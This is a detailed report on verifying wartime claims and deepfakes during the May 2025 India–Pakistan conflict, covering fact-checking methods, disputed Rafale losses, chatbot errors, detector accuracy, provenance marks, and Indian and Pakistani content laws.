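Officers in such an experiment would have radar data to compare with the fakes, but few other people had similar data in May 2025. Verification means establishing whether a claim, image or recording is genuine and shows what someone says it shows. How well people could do this depended mostly on what they could see for themselves.

### Who could check what

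Governments know more about their own losses than about their enemy's. On the morning of 7 May 2025, the Indian air force knew which of its jets had returned. It knew less about Pakistan's losses, because a radar track that suddenly ends may mean that an aircraft has crashed or only that it has dived out of the radar's view. An air force can therefore claim a kill in good faith and be wrong. Intercepted conversations may show whether the aircraft crashed, but a government that publishes them reveals to its rival which communications it can intercept.

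Outside analysts rely on commercial satellite images. These work well for things that stay in place, such as craters and hangar roofs, but they may not capture a wreck that soldiers clear away before the next satellite passes. They also can't show why an aircraft came down.

Fact-checkers mostly examine the files that people post. They can often show that a clip is old, comes from another country or is synthetic, but they usually can't find out whether the event described in the caption happened.

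Most people had only a phone and a television to check reports with. South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, describes a student in New Delhi who panicked on 7 May when television channels falsely reported a Pakistani strike on Sopore, her home town in Indian-administered Kashmir. Someone with relatives in the town can call them, which is quicker than any fact-check. Other viewers can only compare the report with what other channels are showing.

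### A fact-check step by step

The video of wrecked aircraft that spread as proof of damage at Pakistan's Nur Khan air base is a good example of the method, because two Indian organisations, BOOM (2025) and Alt News, each published a check of it. Between them they did the following:

1. They recorded the claim. Users on X had posted the video with a caption saying that it showed Nur Khan and that the damage was huge. Alt News linked to an archived copy, which matters because people delete posts.
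2. They watched the video slowly. Alt News noticed that all the aircraft on the tarmac were passenger planes, which is odd for a military base, and that one had "Sudan" written on its tail.
3. They looked for older copies. A reverse image search takes still frames from a video and looks for matching pictures online. Both organisations found the video in an Instagram post from 31 March 2025, 40 days before India struck the base.
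4. They identified the place. Longer versions of the video showed the names of two Sudanese airlines, Tarco and Blue Bird Aviation, on buildings. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator whom BOOM consulted, matched the scene to satellite images of Khartoum's airport. This kind of matching is called geolocation.
5. They narrowed down the date. Strick found that one of the wrecked planes was intact in an image from 30 November 2024 and damaged by February 2025. News reports from late March described the Sudanese army retaking the airport.
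6. They said what they did not know. BOOM wrote that it could confirm the location but not the incident itself.

The third step was enough to disprove the claim, because a video that was online in March cannot show damage done in May. The later steps gave readers a true account to replace the false one, and also showed that the original Instagram caption was unreliable. According to Alt News, the caption said that the planes were destroyed in May 2023, but Strick's images show at least one of them intact 18 months later.

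The verdict applied only to the video. India had hit the Nur Khan base, but a hurried reader who saw "false" beside its name could easily have concluded otherwise.

This work takes time that fact-checkers did not have. Uzair Rizvi told the Reuters Institute that by the end of 7 May he had examined about 70 different false posts. At an hour each, 70 checks would fill almost nine eight-hour days for one person. BOOM responded by publishing what it had established without waiting for the full story. Its managing editor, Jency Jacob, said BOOM still could not risk a mistake, because it would lose its credibility.

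Pratik Sinha of Alt News said that its fact-checks had reached WhatsApp and that YouTubers had begun to quote them. The attention also brought Alt News defamation lawsuits and harassment, according to South Asian Voices.

### The aircraft India would not count

Fact-checkers can expose a false picture of a crashed jet, but only a government can easily say how many jets it has lost. India gave no number for more than three weeks, while both genuine and false evidence circulated.

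Some of the genuine evidence appeared on the first day, 7 May, when Reuters cited local government sources who said that three fighter jets had crashed in Indian-administered Kashmir. According to the Indian news site South First, BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, authenticated three videos that appeared to show the wreckage of a Rafale in a single field and located at least one of them near Bathinda in the Indian state of Punjab. The team also exposed the pictures of the 2021 and 2024 crashes that Pakistani accounts were passing off as new. Debunking those pictures did not show that the reports of new crashes were false, but a viewer who had seen only the debunked pictures could reasonably have thought so.

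India's official rebuttals did not establish whether it had lost a jet. PIB's *List of Fact Checks since beginning of Operation Sindoor* covers an old video shared as a missile strike on Delhi's airport, a story that an Indian pilot had ejected over Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and a story that Pakistan had captured a female Indian pilot. These rebuttals could all be correct even if India had lost a jet. When asked directly about losses at a briefing on 11 May, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti replied that "losses are a part of combat" and gave no details, The Wire reported. The government had earlier blocked The Wire's website for about a day, until the outlet took down an article on Pakistan's claim to have shot down a Rafale.

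India then acknowledged its aircraft losses in stages. After General Chauhan's admission on 31 May, an Indian defence attaché told a seminar in Jakarta that some aircraft were lost because political leaders had ruled out attacking Pakistani military targets. On 8 July, The Wire reported, the defence secretary, R. K. Singh, objected to an interviewer's use of "Rafales in the plural", which rules out the loss of two Rafales but not of one.

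Outsiders can establish the loss of one Indian aircraft. *India lost combat aircraft in Op. Sindoor* (2026), an opinion article in National Herald, a newspaper linked to the opposition Congress party, quotes the 2026 edition of *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The survey found that open-source imagery had verified the loss of one Rafale, and it referred to Indian "aircraft losses" in the plural. Nobody has publicly shown that India lost six aircraft, as Pakistan claims.

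India has offered even less evidence for its claims about Pakistan's losses. In August 2025, the head of the Indian air force claimed that India had shot down six Pakistani aircraft, one of them from 300 kilometres away. According to Janes, a defence publisher, he showed satellite images of damage on the ground but no visual evidence of the shootdowns. Bloomberg (2025) reported that by October India's claimed total had grown to about a dozen, again without evidence.

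The lack of wreckage photos weakens India's claim to have shot down Pakistani jets but does not disprove it. Jets hit at long range would have come down in Pakistan, where Indian journalists could not go and the army had good reason to remove the debris quickly. Still, villagers in India filmed wrecks within hours, and villagers in Pakistan could have done the same.

### Two counts of the same fleet

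In 2026, India and Pakistan were still arguing about whether India had lost any Rafales. In June, the Indian air force invited bids for five months of maintenance on all 36 Rafales that India had bought. IANS's *Disinformation debunked* (2026) presented the tender as proof that none had been lost, arguing that it would otherwise have covered fewer aircraft. The tender would be good evidence if the officials who wrote it had counted the jets, but they may have copied the number from the purchase contract. A government that wanted to hide a loss would also be unlikely to reveal it in a public tender.

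In November FlightGlobal, a British aviation publisher, listed 32 active Indian Rafales in its yearly directory of the world's air forces, down from 35 a year earlier. The Express Tribune's *UK magazine listing points to loss of four Indian Rafales* (2026) subtracted 32 from the 36 India had bought. According to Madhyamam's *FlightGlobal says active IAF Rafale jets down to 32* (2026), India's defence ministry rejected the figure and pointed out that it had not come from the air force.

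The directory is weak evidence of combat losses. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), which relayed a Middle East Eye report, the directory gives no reason for the change, and its database relies mainly on sightings, flight tracking and published defence information. An aircraft can drop out of such a database because it is under repair or nobody has photographed it lately. The timing is also odd for combat losses, since the directory still listed 35 aircraft at the end of 2025, more than six months after the fighting.

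The same edition reduced Pakistan's fleet of Erieyes, Swedish-made radar surveillance planes, from nine to seven, as Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026) pointed out. Anyone who concludes from the lower Rafale count that the missing jets were shot down should also conclude that the missing Erieyes were destroyed, and so accept part of India's account. Indian social media users had claimed since May 2025 that India destroyed an Erieye in its hangar at the Bholari air base. Clary, in the Stimson Center paper, called the evidence suggestive at best because it came mainly from an interview with a Pakistani officer who had retired twenty years earlier.

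In August 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, proposed a better test, challenging both governments to open their aircraft inventories to independent inspection. Even the pro-government Indian channel Zee News reported the offer, while dismissing his position. Inspectors could check serial numbers against delivery records in a few days. The two governments did not agree to inspections, so newspapers were inferring losses from a trade directory 18 months after the fighting.

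### What satellite images settled

Claims about damage on the ground were easier to check. After India's air strike at Balakot in 2019, Reuters obtained a satellite photograph of the site and compared it with one from April 2018. According to the Reuters Institute, the site looked virtually unchanged, with no visible holes in the roofs, scorch marks or displaced trees. The image cast doubt on the claim that bombs had killed about 300 people there, though it could not prove that nobody had died.

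The Indian air force seems to have learned from the criticism. After the strikes of 10 May 2025, it released satellite images of nine of the eleven sites it said it had hit. Independent images supported most of its claims about air bases. They showed runway craters at Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan, and signs of repair at Sargodha by 11 May. But when Clary wrote, no commercial image had confirmed damage at Rafiqui air base or at the radar sites of Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur. India later displayed its own pictures of burnt radars at Chunian and Arifwala, but those need checking too.

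Both governments claimed to have done more damage than the images show. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, who studied the images for the *Washington Post*, concluded that the Pakistani bases had "suffered some damage, but not of the sort that would disable them". On the Indian side, the images show almost none of the damage that Pakistan claimed. One building at the Udhampur air base may have been hit, but the image is ambiguous.

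People most wanted to know whether there were aircraft in the large hangars that India hit at Sukkur, Bholari and Jacobabad. Satellite images could not show what was under the intact sections of roof.

Jacob thinks official evidence kept false stories down for a while. He told the Reuters Institute that the pictures of the strikes shown at the first Indian press conferences satisfied Indian audiences, who felt no need to invent any. Pakistani accounts posted most of the fake strike footage that day. The flood of false stories on the Indian side began the next day, 8 May, when channels with hours of airtime to fill were getting little from the government. This is one editor's impression, and the Pakistani retaliation that Indians expected would have raised demand for news anyway. But his view fits the aircraft dispute, in which India published nothing and which is still unresolved.

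### Community Notes and Grok

Users of X could look to Community Notes, which volunteers write and rate. X displays a note only if it gets good ratings from people who have disagreed in the past, a rule meant to keep one political camp from using notes against another. The rule probably works badly in a war, when raters in India and Pakistan may agree on very little.

Of the 437 posts that Khan and colleagues at CSOH examined, 73 had notes, or about one in six. The AI-generated picture of the ruined Rawalpindi stadium had no note when they published their report, and neither did a second fake picture of the stadium, which had a million views. The posts in the sample were prominent and on subjects that fact-checkers had already covered, so volunteers had corrections to link to. Notes may have been rarer on obscure posts. The count also doesn't reflect when notes appeared, and a note that arrives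 after most people have seen the post does little good.

Many users instead asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, which made some serious mistakes. An AFP report in Dawn found that Grok had identified the Khartoum video as a missile strike on Nur Khan, the claim that BOOM and Alt News disproved. Grok also said that a burning building in Nepal was "likely" Pakistan's response to Indian strikes. Chowdhury (2025) reports in *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted* that the chatbot also mistook a video game dogfight for real combat and an old video of wildfires in Chile for an attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot.

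On 8 May a user asked Grok about a copy of the Chaudhry deepfake. Grok answered that there was "no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated" and that the content matched reports by credible outlets such as NDTV. Several established newspapers had by then reported the clip as genuine, so agreement with news coverage did not show that it was real. A human fact-checker who only searched for coverage would have made the same mistake. BOOM and others exposed the deepfake mainly by examining its audio.

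Chowdhury also writes that many of Grok's answers during the crisis were accurate. Nobody seems to have counted the right and wrong answers, so the examples show that Grok could fail badly but not how often it did. Prateek Waghre, a technology policy researcher, told Chowdhury that chatbots can't produce reliable facts where none exist yet, as is often the case when news is breaking. Even a much better model would have this limitation.

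Later cases suggest that newer versions of Grok still had the problem. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its wrong answers about an AI-generated video, viewed 6.8 million times, of a destroyed airport. Chandra's *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Grok gave three different locations for one video of an attack on a school in Iran.

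Fact-checks can improve the answers of chatbots, which people now use instead of fact-checks. Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles debunking them. Grok and one version of Google's Gemini corrected a mistake about AI-generated images of the Earth after the article was published, although other errors remained. During a four-day conflict, people will ask chatbots about many claims before fact-checkers have published articles on them.

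### How often detectors and people are right

When a reverse image search finds no original, fact-checkers use detectors, programs trained on real and generated media to tell the two apart. BOOM extracted the audio from the deepfakes of Modi and his ministers apologising to Pakistan and ran it through several voice detectors on Deepfake-o-meter, a free service from the University at Buffalo.

Detectors do much worse on material from the internet than on the collections their makers test them with. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025 by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on suspect media that people had circulated in 2024, in 52 languages. It scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a fake as more suspicious than a genuine item, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The best freely available detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio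 and 45% lower on images than on earlier tests, which would take a nearly perfect detector down to about the level of a coin toss. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic specialists. Detectors and generators have both changed since 2024, so these figures are less useful for judging today's tools than for showing that laboratory results can overstate how well detectors work in practice.

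Ordinary viewers are little better than chance at telling deepfakes from genuine items. A 2024 review of 56 studies by Alexander Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The average was 57.3% for video and 62.1% for audio, but results varied so much between studies that neither was reliably better than guessing. Unlike people scrolling through X in May 2025, the participants usually knew they were looking for fakes. But X users had clues that experiments remove, such as who had posted the clip.

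None of these numbers is specific to Hindi or Urdu. Fact-checkers published scores for the Chaudhry, Dwivedi and Bakshi clips without an error rate for either language, so a reader can't tell how often the same tool would flag a genuine speech in Urdu. A detector trained mostly on English recordings could easily do worse on Hindi or Urdu. Listeners who know the languages have an advantage, as Nighat Dad did with the Urdu in the Chaudhry clip.

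India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, part of a group called the Trusted Information Alliance that includes Indian fact-checking organisations, takes suspicious audio and video from the public through a WhatsApp tip line. Its staff run the files through several detectors, look for visible and audible errors, and consult outside forensic specialists on difficult cases. Its head, Pamposh Raina, told BOOM that the insignia and name tags on generated uniforms were often distorted. Raina also said that whenever one of India's commanders made a statement, "we would always know" that somebody would manipulate it. A checker who expects this can save the original speech before the altered version appears.

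Even a good detector would mislead people who ran every clip through it. Suppose that 1,000 clips circulate during a crisis, that 100 of them are synthetic, and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of the synthetic clips and 90% of the genuine ones. It would flag 90 synthetic clips and 90 genuine ones as synthetic, so half of the flagged clips would be genuine.

| | Flagged as synthetic | Passed as genuine | Total |
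|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine clips | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

If a detector that correctly classifies 90% of both synthetic and genuine clips checks 1,000 clips, 100 of them synthetic, it will flag 90 synthetic clips and 90 genuine ones. Half of its flags are wrong because there are nine times as many genuine clips as synthetic ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 clips were synthetic, it would flag 18 of them along with 98 genuine ones, and about 84% of its flags would be wrong.

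A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If their errors were independent, both would flag 81 of the 100 fakes but only 9 of the 900 genuine clips, so nine in ten clips flagged by both would be synthetic. In practice, both may fail on the same clip for the same reason, such as background music or the compression that messaging apps apply to video. Fact-checkers also make a flag more reliable by testing only clips that already look suspicious, since a larger share of those are fake.

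The 820 clips that the detector passes as genuine can still mislead, because "genuine" here means only that no AI made them. The detector would correctly pass the Khartoum video and the pictures of the 2021 and 2024 crashes. BOOM's fact-checks suggest that such recycled material was much more common in May 2025 than synthetic media, so even a perfect deepfake detector would have missed most of the misleading material that circulated.

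### The liar's dividend

When an automated tool wrongly flags a genuine clip as fake, it can help people who want to discredit the clip. The advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake is called the liar's dividend, and it is easier to gain when everyone knows that fakes exist. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* reports that Grok repeatedly labelled a genuine photograph of a fire in Glasgow as AI-generated when a user asked about it.

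The clearest South Asian example comes from domestic politics. In April 2023 two recordings surfaced in which the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, seemed to accuse relatives of the state's chief minister of amassing a fortune. He said the recordings were fabricated and pointed to how easily machines could now imitate a voice. Independent specialists who tested them for the news site Rest of World disagreed about the first recording but concluded that the second was genuine. He lost the finance portfolio within weeks, so his denial does not seem to have helped him much.

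The nearest equivalents from the India–Pakistan crises concern reports and statements instead of recordings. The Resistance Front used the same tactic without AI when it blamed hackers for its claim of the Pahalgam attack. Four months after *The Military Balance* treated one Rafale loss as verified, IANS reported in its article on the tender that India had consistently dismissed stories of lost Rafales as deliberate disinformation. India can make this argument because much of the material about lost Rafales was fake. Each old crash photograph that Pakistani users posted gave Indian officials another real example of disinformation to cite against the genuine wreckage near Bathinda.

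American experiments suggest that falsely dismissing real events as misinformation may work better against written reports than against recordings. Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues found that politicians who did this won back some support when voters had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video.

In a study of Sudan's civil war, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) collected the most-liked comments under two posts on X, one about an authentic recording that a politician called fake and the other about a deepfake. In July 2023 the politician, Mubarak Ardol, claimed that AI had generated a leaked conversation in which he and others expressed embarrassing views on the 2018 revolution. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to plan attacks on civilians.

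The liar's dividend in this case was close to zero. Of 105 comments on Ardol's statement, 91.4% rejected it and 1.9% accepted it. Of 106 comments on the deepfake of Burhan, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% accepted it.

The 82.1% overstates how many people recognised the deepfake, however. Mohamed counted a comment as distrustful if it rejected either the recording or the story told about it. Some of these commenters thought the recording was real and defended what the general seemed to be saying, for example by arguing that the army needed the buildings. Of the reasons for distrust that Mohamed identified, 37% concerned the reputation of the person posting and only 10.3% concerned signs of AI. The sample is also small, and popular comments are a poor guide to the views of the majority of readers, who did not comment.

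If Indians and Pakistanis judge recordings as the commenters in Sudan did, a genuine recording that embarrasses one army would persuade few of its supporters, even if nobody called it a deepfake. Detectors would make little difference, since most of those commenters were not judging on technical grounds.

Some of Ardol's critics did give technical reasons, pointing out that the recording had several people talking over each other, local slang and a satellite navigation system in the background, which they thought was more than AI could imitate in 2023. They were right about the recording, but the argument gets weaker as the tools improve. Listeners who can no longer use it will have little to go on except what they already think of the speaker.

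## Labels, provenance marks and blocking orders

Listeners who can no longer tell a fake by its sound may have to rely on provenance marks, which are information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was edited. Governments and broadcasters can mark their genuine recordings, and AI companies can mark what their tools generate. Where marks are missing, governments usually resort to ordering platforms to remove a post or block the account behind it.

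### How provenance marks work

One kind of mark is signed metadata. Camera makers, news organisations and AI companies have agreed a common format for it, known as C2PA after the coalition that wrote it. Signing a video takes four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of the video, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one frame.
2. It writes the hash into a note with the publisher's name, the date and any edits.
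3. It signs the note with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds.
4. The viewer's software computes the hash again and checks the signature against the publisher's public key, which anyone can look up.

If both match, the video is exactly the one the publisher signed. A forger who replaces the soundtrack changes the hash and can't sign a new note without the private key. But anyone can delete the note, and a screen recording doesn't include it. Many apps also remove it when they compress a video.

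A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound itself. In one simple design, an image generator makes half the pixels slightly brighter and half slightly darker in a secret pattern. To find the mark, a detector adds up the brightness of the first half, subtracts that of the second half, and divides by the total number of pixels. If the generator shifts each pixel by 1 level of brightness and pixels ordinarily vary by about 20 levels, the result for an unmarked picture of a million pixels will usually be within about 0.02 of zero, because random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of pixels (20 ÷ 1,000). The result for a marked picture will be about 1, far outside that range. In a crop of 10,000 pixels, the random variation is 0.2, so the mark still stands out if the detector can line up the pattern, but in a crop of 400 pixels the variation is as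 large as the mark.

Commercial watermarks use neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but they also spread a faint signal across the file. Each detector finds only the watermark it was built for. People who run a freely available generator on their own computers can usually switch the watermark off.

### What marks would have done in May 2025

A valid mark can show that a general's speech is authentic or that a particular tool made a picture. A missing mark shows very little, because most genuine files don't have one either. Suppose that ISPR signed all its videos and that 95% of the genuine copies still had the signature when people saw them. A fake would then be 20 times as likely as a genuine clip to be unsigned. If forwarding had stripped the signature from 90% of the genuine copies, a fake would be only 1.1 times as likely to be unsigned.

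Neither government is known to digitally sign its video statements. ISPR publishes full recordings on YouTube, and Alt News used one to expose the Chaudhry deepfake. If ISPR had signed its videos, an editor at *The Times of India* could have checked in seconds on 8 May 2025 whether it had issued the clip. The editor would still have needed to check, and even without a signature could have checked Chaudhry's voice that day by telephoning ISPR.

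Signing would have been more useful against the hackers who announced "heavy damage" on the Karachi port's X account, because taking over an account does not give hackers the signing key if the owner keeps it elsewhere. But readers would have had to know that the port signed its announcements.

A signature also shows only who issued a statement, not whether it is true. ISPR could have validly signed its claim that six Indian missiles had landed in Indian Punjab, and Pakistan's government could have signed the montage that included the Arma 3 clip.

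The crisis was a small test of marks on AI-generated pictures. The picture of a crashed Rafale still carried Meta AI's logo, and some of the images of bodies from Pahalgam had traces of watermarks. The marks helped fact-checkers expose the pictures but did not stop people from sharing them. The recycled footage carried no such marks because it was not made or altered with AI, and old cameras rarely add provenance signatures.

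### India's rules of 2026

India has no separate act on deepfakes. It regulates them under the Information Technology Act of 2000, through rules that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) can amend without a vote in Parliament. The ministry amended the rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February. On 26 February, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected the text, which had cited India's code of criminal procedure but not its penal code.

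Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a guide on a government information portal, defines the rules' term "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material that someone has created or altered with a computer so that it looks real and people are likely to mistake it for a real person or event. The definition does not mention AI, so it may be broader than this report's definition of synthetic media. It still leaves out much of what circulated in May 2025.

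| Kind of fake | Example from May 2025 | Does the Indian definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | Chaudhry admitting the loss of two jets | Yes |
| Generated image | Ruined Rawalpindi stadium | Yes |
| Video game footage | Arma 3 clip in a Pakistani government montage | Probably, since a computer generated a scene that passes for real |
| Forged document | Letter about a radiation leak | Yes if AI made it, going by the ministry's guidance |
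| Recycled footage | Khartoum airport shown as Nur Khan | No, because nobody altered the video |
| False report in words | Karachi port "in ashes" | No |

According to Outlook Money, the ministry's guidance exempts routine editing such as removing background noise, steadying shaky video or correcting colours. It treats fake official letters made with AI as synthetic.

Companies whose tools create synthetic material must label it and embed metadata and an identifier. The largest social media platforms must also ask users, before they post, whether their material is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and prominently label any synthetic material. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* adds that platforms must look for unlawful synthetic content without waiting for a complaint.

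NDTV called the required metadata an "unerasable mark". The rules can require the metadata to be permanent, but a person can film the screen with a phone and make a copy without it.

The uploader's declaration would not have caught the Chaudhry clip, because someone who forges a general's confession will also make a false declaration. The technical check might have caught it, since the detector Hive flagged the audio, but not on a platform that checked only the visuals. Detectors make so many mistakes that checking every upload during a war would also put false labels on genuine footage. A "synthetic" label on genuine images of the wreckage near Bathinda would have helped anyone who wanted to deny that India had lost a jet.

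The rules also require platforms to remove unlawful material within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (IANS, 2026) reports that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament in August that the previous limit was 36 hours. The limit for complaints about nudity or impersonation fell from 24 hours to two.

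Three hours would have been fast by the standards of May 2025, when BOOM took about a day to publish an expert's confirmation that the Chaudhry clip was fake. But the limit runs from the notice, not the post, so somebody in authority must first decide to act. India's government had little reason to do so over a clip that flattered India. It left the false reports about Karachi and Lahore uncorrected while it rebutted rumours of attacks on Indian soil. The two-hour limit requires a complaint rather than government action, and on paper it suits the Chaudhry clip well. But the Pakistani army's spokesman, or somebody on his behalf, would have had to write to a platform's Indian grievance officer in the middle of the fighting.

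Platforms also face more legal risk from leaving a post up than from taking it down. Indian law protects them, on certain conditions, from liability for what users post, and the amended rules state that removing material to comply with the rules does not breach those conditions. A platform therefore keeps its protection if it removes a genuine video by mistake, but risks losing it if it ignores a valid notice.

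#### Changes still pending in December 2026

MeitY published a further draft, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Second Amendment Rules* (2026), on 30 March. One clause would require platforms to follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and standard procedures or risk legal action. In August an official said the ministry might bring that clause into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* objects that the ministry calls the draft "clarificatory and procedural" although it would expand censorship and weaken due process. The objection is persuasive because a ministry can issue an advisory overnight without consulting anyone.

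Such a clause could make a recent advisory compulsory. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported that in early December the ministry told platforms to show users the government notices that led to the removal of their posts. Seeing the notices would make it easier for users to contest a wrong removal.

A member of the ruling party also planned a bill to punish the misuse of deepfakes, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026). Private members' bills like this one almost never become law in India.

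### Pakistan's electronic crimes act

Pakistan has no labelling rule like India's. Its main instrument is the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA) of 2016, which Parliament amended in January 2025, three months before the Pahalgam attack. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) does not mention AI, deepfakes or labels. It covers falsehood of every kind, including recycled footage and plain false reports, which the Indian definition does not cover.

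The new Section 26A makes it a crime to intentionally spread information that one "knows or has reason to believe to be false or fake" and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to two million rupees, or both.

The amendment also creates a Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority. Anyone aggrieved by false information can apply to it, and within 24 hours it must issue whatever order it considers necessary. It can order platforms to remove content that is false, that is "against the ideology of Pakistan", or that casts aspersions on members of the armed forces, the judiciary or parliament. The act defines an aspersion as false and harmful, but the authority decides what is false.

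The federal government appoints the authority's chairperson and five of its eight other members, and can give it binding policy directives. The chairperson can act alone to block content, but the authority must ratify the decision within 48 hours. Anyone who objects can appeal to a tribunal, which has 90 days to decide. Blocks under the authority's general powers last 30 days and can be extended once for another 30, so a block could expire before the tribunal ruled on it, and a four-day conflict would probably end before then too.

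PECA was in force throughout the fighting but had little visible effect on Pakistan's own fakes. Khan and colleagues at the DRF write that state-affiliated accounts spread unverified claims of victory and that none of these triggered the new provisions. The wording of Section 26A partly explains this, because a fake Indian admission of defeat is more likely to please Pakistanis than to frighten them. The makers of the Chaudhry deepfake might have met the test, but if they were in India, as the linguistic clues suggest, Pakistani police could not have reached them.

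Police have used the section against others. Pakistan's interior minister told the National Assembly that police had registered 187 cases, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *187 Cases Registered Under Amended PECA to Curb Digital Misinformation*. The total does not show how many cases, if any, involved synthetic media or India. When the bill passed the lower house, Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) warned that parts of the offence were vague and that the authorities had a history of misusing the act. The News' *Free speech concerns rise over PECA amendments* (2026) reported the same objection from the Peace & Justice Network, a Pakistani group, more than a year later. Khan and colleagues cite the arrest of two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha, over their tweets.

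The government argues that lies can cause panic and that the state needs to act quickly. The Karachi rumours show that the danger is real. But the argument would be more convincing if the state had applied its law against panic to its own side. A journalist who doubts an official claim of victory runs a greater risk under that law than the official who made the claim.

### Blocking accounts during the fighting

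On 8 May 2025 X announced that India had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts for users in India. DW reported that X complied but disagreed with the orders, and that in most cases the government had not specified which posts broke the law. The same day the information ministry told streaming services to remove all content of Pakistani origin, including songs and podcasts.

Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes two ways India can remove posts. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act allows the government to order blocking on specified grounds, and Section 79 supports notices about unlawful content. Staff of a company that disobeys a blocking order can face up to seven years in prison, according to JURIST's *Press freedom group urges transparency after India allegedly blocks global news outlets*. The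 December 2026 advisory on showing notices to users does not cover Section 69A, so it would not have helped people whose accounts were blocked under that section.

The orders reached well beyond people who posted fakes. South Asian Voices reports that India blocked thousands of accounts from Pakistan and Indian-administered Kashmir. When X publicised the orders through its policy account, users in India briefly lost access to that account too, according to SabrangIndia. Siddharth Varadarajan, the founder of The Wire, said the block on its website violated the constitutional guarantee of press freedom.

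Reuters' X accounts disappeared in India in July 2025. The government denied issuing a new order. An official told reporters that X had acted late, and by mistake, on the May directive, which the official said was a response to an "aggressive campaign" of lies by Pakistan. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *X accuses India of press censorship after it blocks news outlets’ accounts*, the government said it had asked X to restore access at once and blamed the platform for a 21-hour delay.

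If that explanation is correct, the government did not censor Reuters in July, but Reuters was on the list in May. Reuters had reported jet crashes in Indian-administered Kashmir more than three weeks before India admitted losing aircraft. If X had promptly blocked everything on the list, Indian users would have lost one of the few sources on X with early and partly accurate information about those losses.

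The security argument for blocking is strongest for accounts that repeatedly post fakes. BOOM later found the same four accounts behind many deepfakes of Indian commanders, and debunking their clips one at a time would never have kept pace with them. A government under attack can also reasonably stop its enemy's army from addressing its public directly. But India has not published the list of 8,000 accounts, so outsiders cannot tell what share of them had posted anything false.

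Blocking accounts across the border also could not affect fakes that Indians made and shared among themselves. Indian influencers and newspapers spread the Chaudhry deepfake in India, and The Jaipur Dialogues, which had told its followers to amplify news "true or false", was still posting on 12 May. Blocks can also remove the evidence against a fake. Alt News matched the Chaudhry clip to a recording on ISPR's YouTube channel, a comparison that ordinary viewers can't repeat in a country that blocks the channel.

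Pakistan banned YouTube channels run from India, according to South Asian Voices, but lifted its own block on X on the first day of the fighting. Khan and colleagues note that the state then praised Pakistani internet users for countering Indian propaganda. In doing so, it tacitly admitted that a block also silences people who could answer false claims. Restoring access also let in Pakistani accounts that posted fakes of their own, and no published research separates the two effects.

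### Proposals for platforms and broadcasters

Platforms differed greatly in what they removed. When Khan and colleagues published in August 2026, every X post they had collected from April and May 2025 was still online, while most of the TikTok videos and many of the Facebook and Instagram posts were gone. On YouTube and Facebook, posts by established Indian news channels stayed up even when they broke the platforms' rules, whereas reported posts by individuals were more likely to disappear. This exempted some of the most influential sources, since television channels had spread the false report that Islamabad had fallen.

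Khan and colleagues want platforms to set up special procedures for military crises, with rapid review of battlefield claims, casualty figures and manipulated media. They also ask for detection tools that work in local languages and reports after each crisis on what a platform removed, labelled or restricted at a government's request. A crisis team could have used the fact-checks that BOOM and NewsMeter published on 9 May to act on the copies of the Chaudhry clip on X that had no Community Note. The team could not have done much in the first hours, when newspapers were still presenting the clip as genuine.

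Open data access would help with tracing, and could let fact-checkers find the earliest copy of a clip while the account that posted it still exists. The DRF team relied on two outside researchers for its Bluesky data. X has restricted access by charging for the tools that researchers used.

A South Asian Voices article proposes watchdogs, run jointly by two or more governments, to flag AI-generated content in real time. India and Pakistan have not created one, and in May 2025 its first task would have been to rule on fakes that favoured one of its sponsors. Khan and colleagues propose partnerships between fact-checkers across the border, which is less ambitious but looks more practical. Most of the Indian checkers dated the footage behind the Chaudhry deepfake differently from *The Express Tribune* in Pakistan, and exchanging links could have settled the date.

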